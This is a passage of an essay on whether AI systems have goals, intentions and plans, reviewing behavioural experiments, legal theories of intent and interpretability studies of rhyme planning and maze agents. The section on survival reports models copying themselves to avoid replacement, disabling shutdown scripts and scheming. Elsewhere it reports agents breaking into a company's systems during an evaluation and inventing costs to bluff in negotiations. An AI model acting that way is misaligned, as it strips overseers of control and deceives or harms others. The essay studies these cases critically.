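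In the experiments, the blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres tall, and each measurement had a random error of about 10 per cent. A model could measure a block any number of times. One measurement of an 8-centimetre block is typically off by 0.8 centimetres, but the average of four is off by 0.4, and the average of sixteen by 0.2. Everitt and colleagues first tested how well each model could estimate a block's height, and then gave it larger tasks in which it had to measure the blocks before building with them.

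The tests covered eight models in March and April 2025, and newer models have since replaced all of them. Most didn't make full use of their abilities, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, then built a poor tower without taking them. Like Tom in Butterfill's example, it seemed to act against a reason it could state. However, the comment may have been a typical thing to write at that point, with no influence on what the model did next.

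The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score measures something fairly stable, though it is less clear that it measures wanting. Everitt and colleagues point out that training may also have taught the models to keep answers short or to finish quickly, so a low score could reflect a competing goal. A high score wouldn't establish wanting either, because even a well-made thermostat makes full use of its very limited abilities.

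One of their experiments comes closer to outcome devaluation, the test in which rats stopped working for food that had made them ill. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter and there was no point in bothering. But the discouraging message could have made the model do worse at any task, just as an illness can put a rat off all food. A better test, modelled on Adams and Dickinson's experiment with two foods, would have a model collect two kinds of token by different actions. The experimenter would then tell the model that one kind is now worthless and check whether it stops only the action that collects that kind.

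*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports something a little closer to this. The researchers had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, move step by step through mazes that it read as text. Reflecting or rotating a maze made no significant difference to how well the model did, so it wasn't relying on a particular layout. In one maze, the model had to fetch a key to get through a locked door and reach the goal, and it did so in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its wasted moves took it towards the key.

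The fall from 100 to 17 per cent is the more important result, because it suggests that the model usually fetched the key because of the door, as we would expect if it treated the key as a means. The remaining 17 per cent looks like a habit, perhaps picked up from the many stories and games in which a key is worth taking. But the test differs from devaluation, in which the rats had to combine two things they had learned separately. The model could see the whole maze at every step, including whether it had a door.

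Habits may also build up within a single task. *Technical Report* (2025), an evaluation of goal drift in language model agents, describes agents that had one overall goal but first pursued another goal meant to serve it. The longer this phase lasted, the further the agents' stated goals had moved from the original one by the end. Most of those that had drifted described a mixture of the two goals. This resembles what happened with Adams's rats, whose pressing became a habit with long training, but an agent could also lose track of an instruction because so much text has come after it.

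### Pain in a sentence

In the bumblebee experiment, the bees put up with a hot feeder if the sugar was good enough. In 2024 Geoff Keeling and colleagues, including Jonathan Birch, tested language models for a similar trade-off in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* They told each model to score as many points as possible in a game. In some versions, they added that the option with the most points would cause the model pain, and varied how intense they said the pain would be. In others, they said that an option with fewer points would bring it pleasure.

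For four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, most answers switched in at least one trade-off once the stated pain or pleasure passed a certain level. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 gave up points to avoid the stated pain, however mild it was.

The switch shows that these models can weigh described pain against points. It is very weak evidence that they feel anything, much weaker than the evidence from bees. The bees' feeders were hot, whereas the models only received a sentence about pain in their instructions. The models had been trained on a vast amount of human writing, in which people accept mild pain for a good reason and refuse severe pain. A system would therefore also show a threshold if it continued the text as a person might. Freire and colleagues describe the same difficulty, called the "facsimile problem", in tests of moral judgement, where a good answer may come from reasoning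 about the problem or from reproducing patterns in the training data.

In 2025, Valen Tagliabue and Leonard Dung compared language models' stated preferences with their behaviour. The models moved around a virtual environment and chose between topics of conversation, sometimes with a penalty attached to a choice. Their stated preferences often matched their choices, but their answers to a questionnaire about well-being changed when the experimenters altered the prompts in ways that shouldn't have mattered. The match between statements and choices is some evidence of stable preferences, though both are text shaped by the same training.

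It isn't obvious how to design a better test. Repeating the bumblebee experiment properly would require something that is to a language model what heat is to a bee, and nobody knows what that would be.

### Whether a model wanted to stay switched on

The most public dispute about machine intentions is over whether AI systems want to survive. In July 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told an audience at the Royal Institution in London about a chatbot that copied itself to another server after learning that a different version was going to replace it. He said some linguists would put this down to statistical correlations, but he believed that "this thing really doesn't want to be shut down".

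Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, an essay from April 2026, says that people had supplied the model's goal. It quotes the instructions from a test by Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI systems. The instructions were to advance renewable energy at all costs, and they included the words "nothing else matters". The model then found a company email saying that its operators were shutting it down because they no longer shared this goal. The email also indicated how the model could copy itself.

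The instructions weaken the story as Hinton told it, but the essay doesn't settle the matter. Hinton told the magazine he had relied on a different document, Anthropic's report on its Claude 4 models. Apollo's paper, from December 2024, also reported rare cases of a model scheming when given a goal without such urging.

Where a goal comes from doesn't determine whether someone has it. A cook whose employer tells her to take the dish to the table can still intend to do so. By Ward and colleagues' definition, a model that copies itself in order to promote renewable energy intends to survive, just as Bob intends the garage to burn. The instructions make it implausible that the model wanted survival for its own sake. An experimenter could test this by telling the model that its replacement would promote renewable energy even more effectively. If the model no longer copied itself, survival had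 only been a means.

In his reply to Quanta Magazine, Hinton argued that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can form subgoals will realise that it has to survive to achieve the goals we give it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objected that people don't work like this, since someone who goes to fetch a coffee doesn't start accumulating resources and making sure that nobody can stop her. This is a good objection to the idea that every goal leads to an unlimited pursuit of power, but it is less effective against Hinton's more modest claim, because the same person will step out of the way of a car. Whether a model treats its own survival as a means to its goals depends on the model and the situation, so it needs testing case by case.

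The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo rejects Hinton's argument because he thinks a system that really cared about survival would put it ahead of our tasks, so survival couldn't be a mere subgoal. A living cell has to keep rebuilding itself or it falls apart, so things in its surroundings are good or bad for it. What a language model writes has no effect on whether the model continues to exist. This may be a reasonable account of what it takes to care about one's own existence. But a system could want other things even if its existence didn't depend on them, as a cook can want a dish to reach the table.

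In 2025 Palisade Research reported that some models, including OpenAI's o3, sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut them down before they had finished a series of simple problems. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated the test with instructions making clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, and the interference stopped. This suggests that the models had been trying to finish the problems. Palisade later found that some newer models sometimes interfered even when explicitly instructed not to. Ambiguous instructions therefore can't explain every case, but a strong tendency to finish tasks might, even if the models have no desire to survive.

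Christopher Summerfield and colleagues criticised research of this kind more generally in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compared it to 1970s attempts to teach apes language, when researchers relied too much on striking anecdotes and read human abilities into the animals' behaviour. They found similar faults in work on AI "scheming" and recommended clearer theories and control conditions. This seems fair. An account of one dramatic run can show that a model is capable of something, but without a comparison we can't tell which part of the situation caused the behaviour. The criticism applies equally to those who dismiss such behaviour as role-play, since that is also a claim about its cause. Mitchell herself told Quanta Magazine that a system with access to someone's bank account could do catastrophic harm even if it was only playing a role.

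Sometimes investigators have only the records of an unplanned event. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the agents' behaviour and reasoning and reported in August that they seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked, not to steal the answers. Records can help distinguish these motives because each would lead agents to look for different things. The agents' written reasoning is also useful, though it may not reveal what drove them. *Technical Report* found that agents' stated goals generally matched their behaviour, but in much older models and simpler tasks. To confirm a motive, investigators would have to run the situation again with the scoring explained in advance and see whether the agents still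 attacked.

### Intent in court

Courts can't wait for such experiments, and they often decide about intent without establishing what went on in anyone's mind. In *The Phantom Agent* (2026), Gervais and Nay argue that intent in law is mainly a tool for allocating responsibility. They cite a 1954 case in which a man named Zehmer signed an agreement to sell his farm and then claimed it was a joke. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had given the buyer reason to believe he was serious. Courts also convict corporations, which have no minds, and American statutes recognise contracts that software makes without anyone reviewing them.

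Gervais and Nay propose that courts treat the conduct of an AI system as intentional for particular legal purposes, depending on five factors:

- how far the system chooses its own means without human control;
- whether it persists towards an objective when it meets obstacles;
- whether its design leads people to rely on it;
- how hard it is to explain or reconstruct what it did;
- where someone has deployed it, with a lower threshold in areas such as health care or where children use it.

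Only the first two help much in judging whether the system intends anything. The others concern the people it affects and the difficulty of proving a case against its makers. Courts could therefore treat two identical systems differently if one were used in a hospital and the other in a video game. This makes sense if courts are deciding who should bear a loss, but would be absurd if they were trying to detect intentions.

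Gervais and Nay report two experiments to show that AI systems can display the first two features. In one, an agent had to set up a server program while the experimenters introduced faults such as missing files and blocked ports. In 50 trials it sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different objective. In the other, pairs of agents negotiated a software licence 100 times and always reached agreement. Nobody had told them to bluff, but they invented budget limits and costs to get better terms.

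The bluffing is a good example of a means that the agents' instructions didn't specify. The persistence is harder to interpret, because the agent had only one objective and no reason to abandon it, and a frog persists in wiping off acid too. Telling the agent halfway through that nobody needed the server any more would have been more informative. Gervais and Nay mention that Claude Code, an AI programming tool, designed and ran the experiments and made a preliminary evaluation of them "with minimal human steering". They offer this as further evidence of machine autonomy, but it also makes the results less reliable until someone else repeats them.

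None of this would make a machine a legal person or a criminal. In their scheme, a company that authorises an AI system to negotiate is bound by the contracts the system makes, and a company that releases a system despite knowing of a serious and unjustifiable risk may be guilty of recklessness. Punishing the system would be pointless, because punishment presupposes someone we can meaningfully blame. They argue that attributing intent to a system doesn't treat it as a person under another name, because a finding of intent in one area of law doesn't carry over to others, gives the system no rights, and leaves a human being or a company responsible.

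Ashton and Franklin see a different danger in refusing to recognise intent in algorithms. Some conduct, such as certain attempts to drive a competitor out of business, is illegal only because of its purpose. If software can't have a purpose, a firm might escape these laws by letting software make its decisions. Gervais and Nay's approach would help where the software's behaviour shows a clear purpose that a court can attribute to the firm, but it would help less in criminal cases, where they insist that the guilty mind must belong to a person or an institution.

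Legal intent can also cover outcomes that an agent does not intend in Ward and colleagues' sense. In American tort law, which deals with compensation for harm, someone can intend a harm by knowing with substantial certainty that it will happen. Bob knew that the fire would destroy Alice's car, so a court could find that he destroyed it intentionally, even though he would have lit the fire just as readily if she had parked somewhere else.

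## Looking inside trained AI systems for goals and plans

Two systems can behave alike even though one has stored a response and the other chooses it for its expected result. Scott Alexander's blue-minimizing robot and Wei Dai's version of it are an example. Experimenters look for this difference in rats by changing how much the animal values the outcome. With a trained AI model, they can also read every number inside it and change any of them while it runs, but the numbers aren't labeled with what they represent.

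### Reading, changing and tracing

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It represents each token as a long list of numbers and revises the list in a series of layers, drawing on earlier tokens. These lists are the model's activations, or internal activity, and the model uses them to calculate which token is likely to come next.

To find out what the activations represent, researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that uses the activations to predict something else, such as the word that will end a line of verse. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the activations contained that information, but the model may not have used it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that only ever outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future numbers, even though the task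 requires no planning.

In an intervention, researchers change the model's activations and check what happens to the output. They can copy activations from one run into another, called patching, or push them in a chosen direction, called steering. If the output changes as predicted, the altered state can affect what the model does. It may not have that effect in normal use, because an artificial change can be stronger than anything the model produces by itself. The same problem applies to the electrodes that gave patients an urge to move.

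Researchers use tracing to try to follow the whole route from a model's input to a particular word of its output. For *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic built a replacement for parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model the company released in October 2024. The replacement used 30 million "features", many of which respond to a single recognisable concept, such as Texas or rhymes with "it". The researchers then graphed which features raised or lowered each other's activity in producing a given word.

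Such a graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. The researchers tested it by intervening on the original. They report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published come from these successes.

### Rabbit before the line begins

In one of these examples, Claude completed a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In the graph, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Lindsey and colleagues had instead expected the model to improvise most of the line and look for a rhyme only at the end, as a model that produces one token at a time could do.

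The "rabbit" features also affected the words in between. They promoted features that are active before phrases such as "like a", which can lead to the word "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different transition that suited "habit". Steering changed the final word only when the researchers applied it at the line break.

The researchers then injected features for either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. After a first line about the moon's gentle light, for example, it originally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night", but with "green" injected it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In another poem, injecting "rabbit" led to a line about "a timid hare", which suggests that the features represent the animal as well as the word.

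This is good evidence that a state representing a later word can influence the words leading up to it. How often this happens without an injection is less clear, because the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method may have missed such features in the other poems, or the model may sometimes write a line without planning the word in advance.

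"Green" doesn't rhyme with "light", so the injected word shaped the line even though it broke the rhyme. The intervention shows what a state does once it is present, but not whether the model would normally have adopted that state to achieve some result.

### The same test on open models

Outsiders can't repeat the experiment on Claude, because Anthropic doesn't release the model's internal numbers. Three groups have looked for similar planning in models that anyone can download, and they disagree about how common it is.

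Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared probing with patching in three model families, Alibaba's Qwen3, Google's Gemma-3 and Meta's Llama-3. They trained probes on 1,000 couplets and tested them on 200 more. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme word much better than a probe one token later. In ordinary prose, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing common words.

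They then patched in activations from a poem with a different rhyme. When the first line ended in "fright", for instance, they replaced the activations for that word with those for "fear", and one model went on to write "and hoped that someone would appear". They made such replacements at the rhyme word or at the line break, and counted how often the second line switched to the new rhyme. With every layer patched at once, the results for the largest models were:

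| Model | Patched at the rhyme word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

In Qwen and Llama, the probe can detect the information at the line break, but changing it makes almost no difference because these models draw on the rhyme word itself while they write. Only Gemma-3-27B came to rely on the line break, from about the thirtieth of its 62 layers. Patching a single layer there switched the rhyme in up to 63 per cent of cases.

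Ma and Rui traced most of this effect to five attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. When they replaced only the information these five heads carried from the rhyme word to the line break, the rhyme switched in 57 per cent of cases. Doing the same with randomly chosen heads never switched it. However, the study used only five pairs of poems, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

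Under Hanna and Ameisen's stricter definition, a model plans only if an internal state representing a later word causes it both to produce that word and to choose earlier words that fit it. They tested this with sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it gets to "accountant". The smallest Qwen3 models always chose "a". Of the five sizes they examined closely, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), chose "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases where it was correct.

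Features for "accountant" were active before the article. When Hanna and Ameisen set such features to zero, the models often stopped producing the correct "an". When they multiplied the features by five in cases where a model had chosen the wrong article, it often switched to the right one. Neither change had much effect on sentences that needed "a", which is the more common article and presumably the default. The researchers also tested whether an "accountant" feature might favour "an" directly, with no intermediate step. When they froze the other features to block any indirect influence, the effect became much weaker.

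This is planning one word ahead. It resembles a typist's error of adding the "w" of "writing" to "rapid", except that here the early influence of the later word is useful. The same models did worse on couplets. Steering the features for a rhyme could change the rhyme that the larger models produced, but the words leading up to the new rhyme did not make it easier to reach. The models seemed to write most of the line without planning for the rhyme, then look back for it near the end.

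Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more generous conclusion, that implicit planning is "universal" and present in models with as few as a billion parameters. They tested 23 models by steering, with a direction v that they calculated from two sets of about 85 lines each:

v = 1.5 × (average activations for lines with the new rhyme − average activations for lines with the old rhyme)

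Given a first line ending in "a bird's wing", one Gemma model wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers steered it towards rhymes with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", so the change began several words before the rhyme.

Steering was most widely effective at the rhyme word, usually in the early layers. Changing a word's representation that early may be much like changing the word in the prompt, which would alter any model's continuation. Another test provides better evidence. The researchers deleted the first line of a couplet and the last word of the second, then asked the model to supply the missing word. Every model returned to the original rhyme more often than chance would predict, even though the line it had to rhyme with was gone. The rest of the second line must have carried some trace of its ending. Part of this trace could be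 the subject matter, since words such as "night", "light" and "bright" tend to occur in similar lines.

The disagreement is partly about what to call planning. Maar and colleagues count any preparation that makes the rhyme more likely, whereas Hanna and Ameisen look for a line built to fit a particular ending and mostly don't find it in Qwen3. Both groups find stronger signs of planning in larger models. Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the line break works well in Gemma-3-27B and one earlier Gemma model but has little effect in most others, which agrees with Ma and Rui. So the result for Claude probably isn't peculiar to that model or to Anthropic's method, but it doesn't hold for all language models.

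### A map of the maze

Arghal and colleagues, whose agent sometimes picked up a key it didn't need, also examined the agent's activations as it moved through mazes of 7 to 15 squares a side. They trained a probe to identify whether the activations represented each square as the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor.

The probe identified about 70 per cent of squares correctly. It was imprecise about walls but better at locating the goal. Even in the largest mazes, its best guess of the goal's position was off by less than two squares on average. Arghal and colleagues then worked out the best moves on the map that the probe had decoded, and found that 82.5 per cent of the agent's moves were optimal on that map. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze, an average of 58 per cent were optimal on the decoded map. The researchers take this to mean that many of the agent's failures come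 from an inaccurate internal map of the maze rather than from a failure to aim for the goal.

This may be right, but the agent's moves fitted the real maze, at about 87 per cent, slightly better than they fitted the decoded map. We would expect the reverse if the agent were steering by the decoded map. The researchers suggest that the probe loses detail when its output is limited to one square for the agent and one for the goal. The fit improved when they allowed for several possible positions, though a set of maps is also easier to fit than a single map.

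Another probe predicted the agent's next ten moves all at once from its activations. It got the next move right 41.5 per cent of the time before the agent had written out its reasoning, and 66.5 per cent afterwards. It got the next five moves all right at most 7.3 per cent of the time, using the activations from before the reasoning. Random guessing would do so about 0.1 per cent of the time, but that is easy to beat because a path through a maze often continues in the same direction for several squares.

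The interventions were less successful. The researchers patched in activations from a maze in which the goal or the agent was somewhere else. The agent's moves changed only when they patched every layer at once, and only at the tokens that described the maze or at the token just before the move. Patching a single layer where the probes had read the map had no effect. Patching every layer at the maze tokens replaces the model's whole representation of the maze text, which is close to showing it a different maze. The probes found a map in the activations, but nobody has yet shown that this agent uses it to choose a move.

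### Whether a goal depends on the observer

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that better probes or interventions would settle such questions. They argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any measurement reflects the fit between a system and the model an observer has chosen for it.

Rajcic and Søgaard criticise the behavioural measure in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), in which Matt MacDermott and colleagues turn Dennett's intentional stance into a score. On this measure, a mouse is directed towards cheese to the extent that we can predict its moves by assuming that it is trying to get cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard object that the mouse could take the same path through the maze whether it wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger. They add that if two mice compete and each responds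 to what it expects of the other, the calculation soon becomes unmanageable.

They also object to looking for goals inside a system. Different systems, or even one system, could pursue the same goal through quite different internal states, so a probe trained on some examples may fail on others. Part of the goal may also lie outside the system, as when a mouse gets cheese by searching for something yellow. They cite El-Gaby and colleagues, who found cells in mouse brains that track progress through a task without representing any particular goal.

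One of their examples of internal methods is *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), by Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera. Rajcic and Søgaard describe it as training classifiers on a model's activations, but this seems to be a mistake. In the experiment with a simulated taxi, Xu and Rivera trained 50 policies on rewards concentrated in a few situations and 50 on rewards spread over many. They then trained classifiers to tell from a policy which kind of reward had produced it. *measuring coherence and goal directedness in rl policies*, a post about the same method, explains the reasoning. If a coin toss decides whether a policy π comes from source A or source B, then by Bayes' theorem

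P(A given π) ÷ P(B given π) = P(π given A) ÷ P(π given B)

An 80 per cent probability for A therefore implies that A is four times as likely as B to produce this policy. The classifiers worked well on the taxi, but they detect the policy's origin. Each policy picked the move with the highest stored value, as a model-free learner does, and would have kept sending the taxi to the same place after the reward there had become worthless. Such a classifier can therefore rate a policy as highly goal-directed even if the policy would fail the devaluation test.

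To support their case, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then tried to train another classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance, and they conclude that networks don't encode goals directly. But the weights are the fixed numbers that training produces, and networks with very different weights can do the same thing. Most probes use activations, which show how a network responds to a particular input. Sorting points into two groups is also a doubtful example of a goal. The result is therefore weak evidence about the probes in the other experiments.

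A defender can also answer the question about the cheese. Replacing it with yellow soap would show whether the mouse wanted cheese or anything yellow. Adams and Dickinson used two kinds of pellet in a similar way, and showed that their rats wanted something more specific than food. Further tests could identify what the rats wanted as precisely as anyone liked. The observer chooses which distinctions to test, but doesn't control how the rats respond.

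Rajcic and Søgaard seem right that no single number can measure how goal-directed a system is without specifying a particular goal and a set of alternatives. They also accept that such measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions. Their point about different internal states is a good reason not to conclude from a failed probe that a system has no goals. It is much less of a problem for interventions, because a researcher can find the relevant state in one system and test what it does there, even if it takes a different form in other systems.

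### A target is not yet a want

An intention needs a mechanism too, so the five attention heads in Gemma don't by themselves show that the model doesn't intend to rhyme. A mechanism would count against intention if a cue produced the response and no state represented the result.

The "rabbit" features represent a word that hasn't appeared yet and help select the words that lead to it. No one has found as much in the larva's route from heat to rolling. But having a target isn't enough to show that a system wants something, since a frog's spinal cord also computes a target for its foot. If a target is part of a want, the target should change when the outcome loses its value.

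Researchers could test this with the couplet by telling the model that its reader is tired of poems about rabbits, then checking whether the "rabbit" features weaken at the line break and another rhyme takes their place. As a control, they could say that the reader loves rabbits, since mentioning the animal might itself affect the features.

Even a positive result wouldn't show that the model experiences anything, because none of these experiments tested for experience. A probe for pain would not help much, because a model needs some representation of pain to write about it, whether or not it can feel pain.

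The maze agent would allow a more complete test. Suppose that researchers found the states that represent the key, what the key does and how much reaching the goal is worth, and could change each of them separately. They could then see whether the agent still went for the key in a maze with a locked door:

| Change made inside the agent | If fetching the key is a stored response | If the agent fetches the key for its result |
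|---|---|---|
| It represents the key as being elsewhere | Heads for the new place | Heads for the new place |
| It represents the key as unable to open the door | Still fetches the key | Leaves the key |
| It represents the goal as worthless | Still fetches the key | Leaves the key |

The change in the top row doesn't distinguish the two kinds of system, since Hammond and Miessner's electric dog would also have followed a lamp to a new place. But Arghal and colleagues attempted this kind of change when they moved the goal or the agent. The other two rows correspond to the belief and the desire that Heyes and Dickinson looked for in rats. As in the tests on rats, the change would have to work before the agent had any experience of a useless key or a worthless goal.
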